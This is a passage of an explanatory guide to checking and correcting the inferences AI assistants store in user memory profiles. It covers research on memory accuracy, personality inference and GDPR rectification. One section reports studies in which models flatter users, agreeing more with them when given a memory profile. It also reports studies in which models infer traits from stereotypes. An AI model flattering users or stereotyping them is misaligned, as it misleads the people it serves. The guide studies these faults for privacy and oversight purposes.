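Mistakes in the lists can change the estimate. If the model invented 5 of the 10 items that only probing found, removing them lowers the estimate to 40 × 25 / 20 = 50. If Nora fails to recognise 5 reworded entries as matches, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80.

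She should therefore treat 60 as a probable minimum and use it to decide whether to press the provider further, but it won't prove that a response is incomplete. A dated screenshot of an entry missing from the copy is much better evidence, provided she hadn't deleted the entry before the provider prepared the copy.

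## Judging whether the profile is right and what it does

Nora knows that she isn't planning to resign, so she can judge that entry at once. "Fears failure" is harder because it describes her psychology, and people don't always judge such descriptions of themselves accurately. She also needs to know whether an entry changes the answers she gets. A wrong entry that never affects the answers matters much less than one that leads the assistant to steer her away from a promotion.

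### What the donated records contain

Dash and colleagues took their 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT records that 300 people had obtained through their right of access and donated. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes this collection. They analysed the records of 80 of these people, mostly from the United States and Europe, who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The records logged each use of ChatGPT's memory tool, "bio", and from this log the researchers took the text that ChatGPT saved and the user's message just before it. The entries belonged to 65 of the 80 people. Nora could also search her own export for "bio", but this would find only the older kind of saved memory.

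To see how often users had asked for an entry, the researchers searched the preceding messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 messages contained a request, so 96% of the entries had no detectable one. A keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways, and users may welcome an entry they didn't ask for, such as a note that they are vegetarian. Still, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found a similar share in a larger and very different sample of 7,051 entries from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Its search covered several languages and allowed for misspellings, and it found no request behind 95.4% of the entries.

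Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify what the entries were about. They gave it definitions of seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, beliefs, desires and intentions, and it found at least one in 52% of the entries. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model 93% of the time on average.

The 52% figure sounds more intimate than it is because "desires" includes ordinary preferences and goals, such as wanting more energy during the day. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries.

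GPT-4o also judged that 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, but the human annotators agreed with it only 74% of the time. The figure is also too low under the legal definition, because nearly any statement about a user in that user's account is personal data. The finding on sensitive data is more useful. About 7% of the entries contained special-category data, and 35% of the participants had health information in their memory, although OpenAI had said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive details unless the user asked.

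Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of their entries. That figure probably overstates the problem, because most of these entries only gave an age, gender or job, and the same classifier put 82% of all entries at the lowest privacy risk. Their examples are more worrying than their totals, because they show ChatGPT turning a question about a current symptom into a lasting description, such as a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough". The researchers had replaced identifying details, so the examples illustrate the pattern but are not exact records. Nora's worry over one email became "fears failure" through the same change from a state to a trait.

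### Why a grounded entry can be false

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what the user had written. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's text. The average was 47% when they compared each memory only with the message that led to it, 63% with the earlier messages in that conversation added, 70% with the memories from that conversation added as well, and 84% with the user's whole history.

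Suppose ChatGPT had saved the entry "Has to give notice after four years' service". Six of its eight words appear in Nora's question about how much notice someone with four years' service needs to give, so it would score 75% on that message alone. The other two, "has" and "after", almost certainly appear elsewhere in her chats, which would raise the score to 100%. The entry would still be false, because it is her colleague who has four years' service.

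Another weakness of the whole-history figure is that the history includes older memory entries, so a wrong entry can supply the words that make a newer one look grounded. If Nora's memory already contains "is planning to resign", the entry "wants advice on how to resign" scores better because of it.

In the researchers' other test, GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the user's text, which avoids the problem of counting words. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5 with the whole history. Two of the researchers rated 50 entries themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. But this test measures whether the entry follows from the text, and the text may not be about the user. In one case, someone asked ChatGPT to give a named person, who seems to be fictional, a more interesting job than travel writer. ChatGPT saved that the person's occupation was now creative director.

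The researchers did not ask the donors about their entries, so they could not measure whether the entries were true. They also note that their sample is small and covers one product, and that language models are imperfect judges. Both studies used data from before OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, so they do not show how accurate the newer summaries are.

### What people say about inferences from their own chats

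Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 participants to rate inferences that the researchers' software had drawn from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. The participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate.

Each participant chose six inferences that stood out, and the software added the six it rated most sensitive, so the 77% doesn't describe a typical profile. The participants were also few, American and mostly very familiar with AI. The software simulates inferences an assistant could make, but no company is known to store these particular ones.

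About 10% of the inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and the participants' explanations suggest how such errors arise. The software had treated a detail in a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant, treated a single request as a habit, and inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a business course. It had also drawn on messages from another person who shared the account.

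People did not always welcome accurate inferences. They rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.7 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for those that were neither. Nora could therefore reasonably want to remove "fears failure" even if she decided it was true.

Many users are also unsure how remarks get into a profile. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some believed an assistant remembers things only within a single chat, and others thought memory meant training the model on their conversations. Someone who believes memory is limited to a single chat would have little reason to search an old chat about something else for the source of a profile entry.

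### How well models infer personality and private attributes

Personality research usually measures people on five broad traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, is the closest of the five to "fears failure". Researchers typically test a language model's estimates of these traits by comparing them with people's own answers to a questionnaire.

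Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people answer 20 questions in conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then complete a standard questionnaire. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, with neuroticism at 0.44 (0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An earlier test, *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), found an average correlation of about 0.44 when the chatbot tried to draw out people's personalities.

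A correlation of 0.44 is respectable in psychology but weak as evidence about one person. Squaring it gives 0.19, so the model's scores account for about a fifth of the differences between people. Suppose the model only had to place each person above or below the average for neuroticism. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of a correct placement is

1/2 + arcsin(0.44)/π ≈ 0.65

Even after a conversation designed to reveal personality, the model would still put about one person in three on the wrong side, compared with one in two by guessing.

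Ordinary chats are harder to use. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained smaller text-classification models to put each person in one of three classes for each personality trait. The best accuracy was 61%, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, and the models did better with longer histories but struggled with conscientiousness. Chats about relationships and personal reflection were more informative than others, and accuracy for extraversion in these chats was 44% above the baseline.

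Other results range from poor to impressive. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used 555 interviews and found that the models had limited ability to infer personality. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) found no set-up that was consistently reliable. But in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), Wright, Ringwald and colleagues reported that seven commercial models agreed with people's own ratings as closely as established methods do, such as ratings by people who know them. The University of Michigan announced the result in *Say what's on your mind*, suggesting that AI might understand people better than their family and friends do.

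Differences in the source material probably explain much of the disagreement. Wright and colleagues used daily video diaries and people's spontaneous thoughts, which are full of feelings and events. Nora's chats are largely emails, work questions and dinner plans. An assistant that concludes from these chats that she "fears failure" has less to go on than the models in the most successful study. Even friends and family agree only partly with how people describe themselves.

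Factual attributes can be easier to infer, but the errors are not random. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the logs of 1,057 users, removed the messages in which they described themselves, and asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They measured the results with a weighted F1, which combines how many of the model's labels were right with how many of the people in each group it found. On this scale, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

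The model labelled half the women as men. It misplaced about half the Pakistani users, often as American or British, and identified nobody aged 45 or over correctly. Its written explanations relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as male and fluent English as American. A woman who mostly asks an assistant about code is therefore more likely than average to have a wrong entry. An adviser who checks many profiles could look for such patterns.

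### Why a wrong description can feel right

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed them all the same description, presented as their individual results. Forer had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. The description included the line "you tend to be worrisome and insecure inside". The students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

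Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. People accept vague descriptions as uniquely their own, and *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) notes that they do so especially when they are inclined to accept positive feedback. "Fears failure" would fit in Forer's list. Most people have feared failing at something, so Nora could find it convincing even if the assistant had picked it at random.

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect with AI. In the study, 238 people played an investment game and then saw made-up predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI, to astrology or to personality psychology. The reference group, which received positive predictions, rated the validity of the AI's predictions at 5.1 out of 7. Predictions attributed to astrology scored 0.66 points lower. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower than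 positive ones.

Given the result for negative predictions, users contesting a profile may leave flattering errors alone and object to accurate entries they dislike. Nora should therefore check "is a natural leader" as carefully as "fears failure".

In the experiment by Matšenas and colleagues, the chatbot's scores agreed only moderately with the questionnaire's, yet participants rated the accuracy of both at about 4 out of 5. Forer's students gave a similar rating to a description that had nothing to do with them. The tests differ in design, so the similar ratings may be a coincidence, but a user's feeling that an entry fits is clearly weak evidence that it is true.

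### When the user is wrong about herself

A provider could turn this argument against Nora: if people are poor judges of descriptions of themselves, her denial that she fears failure shouldn't count for much either. Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire is itself a self-report, that nobody can observe personality directly, and that checking one against the other is partly circular. Wright and colleagues found that the models' scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental-health outcomes, which suggests the scores capture something real. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study said the software revealed patterns he or she hadn't noticed in months of chats.

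This is a good argument against letting users' denials settle every question, but a much weaker one for keeping the entry. Nora might be wrong about herself, but that doesn't make the assistant right, and it still needs evidence from more than one email. The chats are also a skewed sample. People ask for help with the emails that worry them and don't mention the ones they send without worrying, so an assistant sees far more of Nora's anxious moments than her colleagues do.

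How much weight a user's word deserves depends on the claim in her profile. She has the best evidence about her present intentions, so her denial should normally be enough to reject "is planning to resign". For a trait, her view is one piece of evidence, and her sister or a close colleague may have seen things she hasn't. For a diagnosis, a medical record matters more than her view or theirs.

### Auditing a single entry

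Nora can start by deciding what sort of claim an entry makes. She then finds the messages behind it, either through the access request or by searching her export, and writes down at least two other explanations for them before deciding which is most likely. She can look for the kinds of errors that Monteiro and colleagues found, such as those involving somebody else's situation, pasted text, a one-off task, fiction, or a passing mood.

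| Entry | Kind of claim | Source | Other readings | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a difficult relationship with her manager | Fact she stated | Three chats in spring | It described a bad few weeks | Nora's word on whether it is still true |
| Is planning to resign | Present intention | A question about notice periods | She asked for a colleague; she was curious | Nora's word, which her colleague could support |
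| Fears failure | Lasting trait | One email and one remark | She was worried about that email; it was a figure of speech | Behaviour on many occasions, if anything |
| Has diabetes | Health fact | Questions about a meter and low-sugar meals | She was helping her father | A medical record |

The last step is to label the entry as true, false, out of date or unsupported. The "unsupported" label matters most for psychological entries. Nora can't show that "fears failure" is false, but she can show that it depends on one email and that ordinary worry explains the email equally well. Repeats of the claim in a summary or later chat don't count as further evidence if they come from that email.

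### A blind test with decoys

Tracing the source doesn't protect Nora from the Barnum effect, because she already knows which entries are hers, but a blind test can. An adviser takes ten psychological entries from her profile and pairs each with one from the profile of a volunteer of similar age and occupation, who has agreed to share it. The adviser removes names, places and job details, rewrites all twenty in the same style, and shuffles the order within each pair. Someone who knows Nora well but hasn't seen the profile, such as her sister, then picks the entry in each pair that they think describes Nora.

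If the entries were all equally vague, her sister would be guessing and would have an even chance on each pair. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers. Ten of them have exactly nine right and one has all ten right, so the chance of at least nine is

(10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

Guessing would get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time, so a score of eight is weak evidence at best. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If six of the entries come from the dispute with the manager and her sister knows about it, that alone could give the sister six right answers.

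A score of nine shows that the profile fits Nora better than it fits somebody similar, but not that it is accurate. Her sister might choose "is planning to resign" over "loves her job" because she knows work has been difficult, although both are wrong. Conversely, "wants to do her work well" may be equally true of Nora and the volunteer, in which case her sister could only guess.

It also helps if Nora's sister rates how well each of the twenty statements describes Nora, from 1 to 5, before learning whose profile it came from. If the volunteer's entries score nearly as high as Nora's, Nora's profile mostly contains statements that fit anyone. Nora could take the test herself only if she hadn't yet read that part of her profile.

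### How a profile changes the answers

The best-documented effect of a profile on an assistant's answers is excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, matching the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

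Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's full chats, and with a short memory profile made from those chats.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full chats (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
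| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Newer models have since replaced all five in the main products. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly, so the effect is avoidable.

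An accurate inference can also distort an answer. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain policy on ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had guessed those views correctly, and the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Much of the agreement doesn't depend on who the user is. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the same questions with many personas. Only 5.5% of the sycophantic answers were specific to particular profiles, meaning that at most a quarter of the personas got a sycophantic answer to the same question. Two smaller models often agreed too readily without any sign of the profile in their answers. The paper interprets this as hidden influence from the profile,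 though a model that flatters everyone would produce the same pattern. Either way, Nora can't rely on phrases like "since you fear failure" to recognise an answer that agrees too readily.

Overuse of personal details is easier to spot because the details appear in the output. Willison didn't need statistics to notice his home town in a picture of a dog in a pelican costume. A change in tone, or in which option an assistant recommends first, is much harder to see in a single answer.

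### Testing one entry's effect

To look for these hidden effects, Nora can write 20 prompts on which the entry "fears failure" might matter, such as whether to apply for a promotion, lead a project or ask for a pay rise. Before running them, she predicts how the entry will change the answers, for example by making the advice more cautious. She then runs each prompt twice in new chats, once with the entry in the assistant's memory and once without it. A friend who doesn't know which answer is which marks the more cautious one in each pair, and Nora leaves out any ties.

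The friend is necessary because assistants give different answers to the same prompt each time, and Nora would tend to see what she expects. If the entry had no effect, each pair would be as likely to go one way as the other. Suppose the answer with the entry is the more cautious one in 15 of the 20 pairs. Of the 1,048,576 possible patterns, 21,700 have at least 15 pairs going that way. That is about 2.1%, and counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it:

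p = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

Statisticians call this a sign test. A p-value of 0.04 means that a result at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the entry made no difference. It doesn't measure the size of the difference. The friend should also say whether any answer would have led a reader to act differently.

The test can mislead in both directions. If Nora tested ten harmless entries this way, she would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one result this uneven. If an entry made 70% of the answers more cautious, 20 pairs would produce a result of 15 or more only about 42% of the time. A negative result from 20 pairs is therefore weak evidence that an entry is harmless.

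A third run with a neutral entry, such as "enjoys walking", in place of "fears failure" would also help, because Nora might otherwise blame one entry for something that any text about her would cause. Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated conversations made two of the models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates the effect of a particular entry from the effect of any added text by giving models both profiles that match the user and profiles that don't.

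If she deletes the entry, the assistant may still find the old email through chat search, and then both runs would contain the same information. Her test chats could also add new memories, so she should use temporary chats if they can read existing memory. An adviser who can program could avoid both problems by copying the profile text from the access response into a model through the developer interface and changing only the one line. That shows how the text affects the model's answers, though the consumer app may add instructions that change the result. The provider can run the cleanest test because it controls everything the model receives.

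### The picture inside the model

A model can also make guesses about the user that are never saved as profile entries. Its activations, the long lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes a conversation, can encode these guesses. The settings page shows stored text, so it can't show them. The guesses also don't depend on stored memory. Zaman and Garimella found most of the signal for gender and country in the first 5% of a person's history, which suggests that a new chat could soon give the model some evidence of these traits.

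In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues, a group led from Harvard, built a dashboard called TalkTuner that displays such guesses while a person chats. They worked with an open model, because they needed to read its activations. They started with conversations in which they knew the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each attribute. If h is the list of activations, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b and computes

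score = w · h + b

A high score means the activations resemble those from conversations with, say, a university graduate. The dashboard showed these scores as bars that changed during the conversation.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. Adding a multiple of w to them pushes the model towards treating the user as a graduate, and if its answers change accordingly, the information affects what it writes. Users could make such changes from the dashboard. In the researchers' user study, people liked seeing the model's profile of them, and it helped them notice biased answers.

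A probe finds only the attributes someone trained it to find, so TalkTuner would not have shown "fears failure". In 2025 Transluce, a research lab, published a method that tries to remove this limit by training a second language model to describe, in ordinary sentences, what the activations encode about the user. These descriptions are easier to read than a bar chart, but the second model can also be wrong, so Nora would have to judge both the first model's guess and the second model's description of it.

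None of the six main assistants offers such a display. The companies behind the closed models could build one, but Nora can't, because she has no access to the activations. She can only test from outside, for instance by asking the same question in two temporary chats without memory, one opening with her anxious email and the other with a neutral one. If the advice about promotion differs, the model is reacting to the email itself, and editing her profile would not prevent that.

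## Getting a wrong inference corrected

Nora can edit some entries in the settings, but an edit there may not reach every copy. Article 16 of the GDPR lets her ask the provider to correct the rest. The correction works only if the provider accepts that the entry is wrong and its software doesn't produce it again.

### What Article 16 covers

Article 16 gives people the right to have incomplete data completed as well as wrong data corrected, for example by adding a statement of their own to the incomplete data. Silva Gomes (2025), in *Data subject rights in the era of AI*, argues that the right to completion covers data that are true but misleading, such as a record that includes court proceedings against someone over a debt but omits the finding that somebody else owed the money. The entry "Asked about notice periods" would mislead in the same way without a note that Nora was asking for a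 colleague.

The GDPR doesn't define accuracy. In Nowak's case, the CJEU held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the controller collected the data. An exam measures what a candidate knows, so wrong answers are accurate data about the candidate, who can't have them corrected afterwards. The examiner's comments are accurate as long as they record what the examiner really thought.

A provider could use that to argue that the entry about Nora is accurate, since its model did conclude from her email that she fears failure. But an examiner's comments are meant to record an evaluation, whereas an assistant's memory is meant to tell the model what the user is like, so the entry is accurate only if Nora does fear failure.

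A later judgment, *Deldits*, supports this reading. VP, an Iranian, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 with medical certificates stating that VP's gender identity was male. The asylum authority still registered VP as female and later refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), if the register's purpose was to identify VP, the entry should refer to VP's lived identity. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, within reason, but never for proof of surgery. A psychiatric diagnosis could be enough.

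The demand for surgery was also only an administrative practice. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) reproduces the court's view that a state can restrict the right to rectification only through legislation. A company's internal policy of never correcting inferences would presumably carry even less weight.

### Three obstacles for inferences

Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, read the case law as requiring people to prove an error with objectively verifiable evidence. That is easy for a date of birth. For inferences, they identify three problems:

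- **Verifiability.** Nobody can show that a prediction is wrong until the time comes, so the provider can refuse to change it.
- **Objectivity.** Only the person concerned experiences an emotion, and a statement such as "I wasn't afraid" is not objective evidence. The system's version may be no better founded. In a test of eight commercial programs that read emotions from faces, accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%.
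- **Awareness.** People can't dispute an inference they don't know about. Companies often treat inferences as trade secrets and leave them out of their answers to access requests.

The *Deldits* judgment, which came after Häuselmann and Custers wrote, makes the objectivity problem less severe. The court asked only for evidence that an authority could reasonably require, and it took the person's lived identity as the standard for a register meant to identify people. It didn't decide whether a person's word alone would be enough, because VP had certificates. The awareness problem is also smaller with assistants, since Nora can read at least part of her profile in the settings.

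Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 16 covers inferences. In the *SCHUFA* case on credit scores, the Advocate General, who advises the court, suggested that people could correct the data that went into a score. That would seem to exclude the score itself, and the court didn't address the point. Häuselmann and Custers reject this limit because Article 16 covers inaccurate personal data of any kind. Even on the narrow view, Nora can argue that a memory entry is an input as well as an output. Once the assistant uses "is planning to resign" to advise her on a course, the entry is part of the data behind that advice.

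Opinions are harder to correct. Häuselmann and Custers accept that the right to correction isn't meant to change value judgments, because forcing a company to change its opinion could interfere with its freedom of expression. But they doubt that a company can claim that freedom for a statement a machine generated.

A provider could avoid much of this dispute by labelling stored inferences as inferences. "Fears failure" reads like an established fact, while "Inferred from one email: may fear failure" shows how little evidence supports it. EU rules on police data already require authorities to distinguish facts from opinions, which Häuselmann and Custers call highly problematic in practice. The distinction should be easier for an assistant to make, because the software can record whether it copied a statement from the user or derived it.

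They propose reversing the burden of proof, so that a provider would have to correct a disputed inference or stop using it unless its own interests prevailed. The right to object already works much like this where the provider relies on legitimate interests. Nora should therefore object to "fears failure" in the same letter that asks for its correction.

### Choosing a remedy for each kind of claim

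| Entry | Kind of claim | What Nora can offer | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Leeds | Fact | Her address | Replace it |
| Is stressed | Passing state | The date of the chat | Add the date, or delete it |
| Is planning to resign | Present intention | Her own statement | Replace it |
| Fears failure | Trait | The single email behind it | Delete it, or describe only the event |
| Will leave her job within a year | Prediction | Nothing conclusive until the year is over | Correct what it relies on, then object |

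Adding a date is usually enough to correct an entry about a passing state. For example, "was anxious about an email in April" stays true after the anxiety has passed. Thomas Helbing's *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)* explains that data about a particular moment don't need updating, because changing their substance would distort them.

Nora can challenge a prediction by correcting the information behind it. If the system predicts that she will leave because it wrongly inferred that she was asking about her own notice, she can have that inference corrected and ask the provider to generate the prediction again. If she still dislikes the result, objecting is the better route.

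Correcting a health entry needs care because the evidence for the correction can reveal more than the mistake did. A provider that asked for a medical letter before removing "has diabetes" would collect new health data to correct a guess based on dinner recipes. The user's explanation that the glucose meter belongs to her father should be enough, and deleting the entry is better than replacing it with one about his health.

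When the user and the provider can't agree, the provider can keep the disputed data alongside the user's own account. Häuselmann and Custers describe a proposal by Ausloos, Veale and Mahieu to do this without either party deciding which version is true. Häuselmann and Custers object that the GDPR doesn't say what a controller must do with the user's statement. Silva Gomes adds that keeping both versions doesn't give people control over their data.

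The label "inferred, disputed" is useful when a person will read the entry. If an employer's system had already received "is planning to resign", deleting it would hide what a manager had relied on, while a dispute note would warn the next reader. When only a model will read the entry, the label is much less useful and deletion is better, because "fears failure (disputed)" still puts "fears failure" into the model's input.

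Nora's right to restrict the use of an entry also applies while the provider checks its accuracy. Article 19 requires it to tell anyone who received the data about a correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Her request might read:

> Under Article 16 GDPR, please correct the entry "Is planning to resign". I asked about notice periods for a colleague and intend to stay in my job. Please also correct any summary or later entry that repeats the error, and prevent your system from inferring it again from the same chat. The entry "Fears failure" is based on one email. Under Article 21, I object to its use and ask you to delete it. If you refuse, please mark it as an inference that I dispute and add this explanation. Please restrict the use of both entries while you check, and tell me who has received them.

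Google accepts requests to correct personal data in Gemini's responses through the same form and "Report legal issue" option that it uses for objections. A response and a stored entry are separate, so Nora should name both in her request.

### California's right to correct

California's right to correction covers inaccurate information that a business "maintains" about a consumer, according to the statute reproduced in Prighter's *Consumers’ Right to Correct Inaccurate Personal Information*. This right is wider than the state's right to deletion, so Californians may find it easier to have an inference corrected than deleted.

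Regulations from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), let a business refuse a correction if the information is more likely than not accurate, given all the circumstances. The business must consider whether the information is objective or subjective, how it obtained the information, and any documents about it. For the inference "fears failure", it would have to weigh one email against the user's explanation. If a business is not the source of the information and has no documents to support it, the consumer's word may be enough. This rule doesn't quite help with an inference, because the provider is the source.

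The regulations also require the business to keep the information corrected. In their example, a company gets regular updates from a data broker and must prevent the next update from overwriting a correction. A background synthesis that rereads an old chat creates much the same problem, although the regulations don't mention it. The business must also show consumers the information it holds on request, so that they can confirm the correction.

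A business may delete disputed information instead of correcting it if deletion doesn't harm the consumer or the consumer agrees. If it refuses to correct health information, the consumer can add a statement of up to 250 words for each item. The business must make that statement available to anyone to whom it discloses the disputed information if the consumer asks. The GDPR also provides for a supplementary statement but doesn't attach such a detailed duty to it. The business can also reject a repeated request for six months unless the consumer supplies new documentation, so it helps to send all the evidence the first time.

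### How a corrected inference returns

Suppose Nora replaces "Is planning to resign" with "Intends to stay in her current job". Her question about notice is still in her chat history. If a background synthesis rereads that chat every night, it could repeat the mistake.

Imagine that the chance is 10% on each run. The chance that the inference stays away for one night is 0.9, and for 30 nights in a row it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The chance that it returns at least once is

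1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If a corrected inference has a 10% chance of returning on each run, it has a 52% chance of returning within seven runs, so a correction that survives a week could easily fail later. At 1% per run, the chance is 26% within 30 runs and 97% within a year of nightly runs.

The 10% is only an illustration, because OpenAI publishes neither an error rate nor a schedule for its synthesis. The calculation also assumes that each run is independent, but the same model rereads the same words, so if it interpreted a chat correctly yesterday, it will probably do so today. If the model misreads the same one chat in ten every night and never misreads the other nine, the average error rate is still 10% per run, but a given inference has only a 10% chance of returning within 30 nights.

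The true figure probably lies between those extremes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that the same material produced different memories depending on the order and grouping of the updates. The experiments used an AI's notes on solved tasks instead of user profiles, but they suggest that repeated runs can vary. With a new model or new instructions, the assistant would also reinterpret every old chat.

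### Correcting what came from the mistake

A mistake can persist after it is corrected if the assistant has saved conclusions based on it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and saved its own yes-or-no conclusions. The researchers then corrected the wrong facts and asked 462 questions. The answers were 90.7% accurate when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% accurate when the researchers removed it. Accuracy was 99.1% when they replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same length, so the outdated content caused most of the errors.

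To find entries derived from a wrong inference, a system needs a record of what each entry came from. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws everything derived from a corrected memory and restores selected entries after repair. This prevents the assistant from using suspect entries in the meantime.

The provider may be able to trace a correction without logging every connection between entries. In the simulation by Chae and colleagues, a model noted only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. With the longest chains of reasoning, its notes covered about half of the entries derived from a corrected fact, but 95–100% of those that had become wrong. Random notes of the same size covered about two-thirds of the wrong entries. The simulation used simple logical rules, so the result may not carry over to judgments about character.

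Keeping every entry that has some other support can also be a mistake. The entry "Is avoiding long-term commitments at her current employer" relies on both the false entry about resigning and Nora's reply that she would skip the course. A repair that kept any entry with at least one source unaffected by the correction would wrongly keep this one.

Nora's case differs from the simulation because her chat was accurate and the system misread it. Recomputing the entry from the same chat could repeat the mistake, so the provider should attach the correction to the chat as well as the entry. Nora can try this herself by reopening the chat and adding "I was asking for a colleague", although a system that reads passages separately might miss the addition.

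### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Can the inference return? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Replaces the stored sentence | Yes, from the chat or a later entry | A synthesis may reword the new text |
| Adding a contradicting statement | Puts the user's version beside the old one | The old version never left | The model may follow either |
| Pinning | Prevents the system from rewriting the user's version | Yes, alongside the pinned text | The pinned text may appear in unrelated chats |
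| Suppression | Tells the assistant not to use or mention something | The system still holds it | It may still affect answers |
| Removing the source | Deletes the chat or file | Only from other sources | The user loses the chat and the evidence in it |

None of the six main providers describes a way to stop its background process from changing a corrected entry. The closest substitutes are ChatGPT's custom instructions and Gemini's saved instructions, which users write themselves. Google keeps Gemini's until the user deletes them. Nora would do better to phrase hers positively, as "I intend to stay in my current job", because "I am not planning to resign" would bring up resignation whenever the model reads it.

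ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option suits information that is true but unwelcome, and is a poor response to a justified correction request. OpenAI promises only that the option reduces future references, and an assistant could stop mentioning Nora's fear of failure while still giving her cautious advice because of it. Hiding inaccurate data also does not meet the provider's duty under Article 5 to correct or erase it.

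Deleting the source is the most reliable way to correct a false inference, but an inference often has more than one source. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes memory systems that show the model related older memories whenever it writes new ones, so a new memory can draw on old ones. One test run produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that the system must also remove later messages derived from the deleted ones, or the content can reappear.

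Nora's best way to fix the entry "is planning to resign" is to save a copy of the chat as evidence, correct the entry and the lines that repeat it, and then delete the chat. If she wants to keep the chat, she should add the explanation to it and recheck the profile over several weeks.

### Why a lasting block has to remember something

A provider could instead block the inference permanently, using a filter that compares each new entry the system proposes with a list of statements the user has rejected. The filter has to keep some record of what it blocks, so as long as the system has other sources from which it could draw the inference again, the provider cannot both forget the inference completely and guarantee that it will not return.

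The provider can choose how much of the wrong inference to keep. Keeping the full sentence "Is planning to resign" gives the filter the most information but preserves the false claim. Keeping only a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text, hides the wording. But a paraphrase such as "Intends to leave her job" produces a completely different code, so the filter would miss it.

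An embedding would catch the paraphrase, but "Is not planning to resign" could be similar enough that the filter would also block Nora's own correction. A language model could tell the paraphrase from the correction, but it would need readable text.

A broader rule such as "store no inferences about this user's career plans" doesn't repeat the false claim, though it still shows that she restricted the subject. It would also block useful entries, such as a promotion she is working towards. A rule that excludes one chat from future syntheses keeps only a reference to that chat, but the assistant could still draw the same inference from another source.

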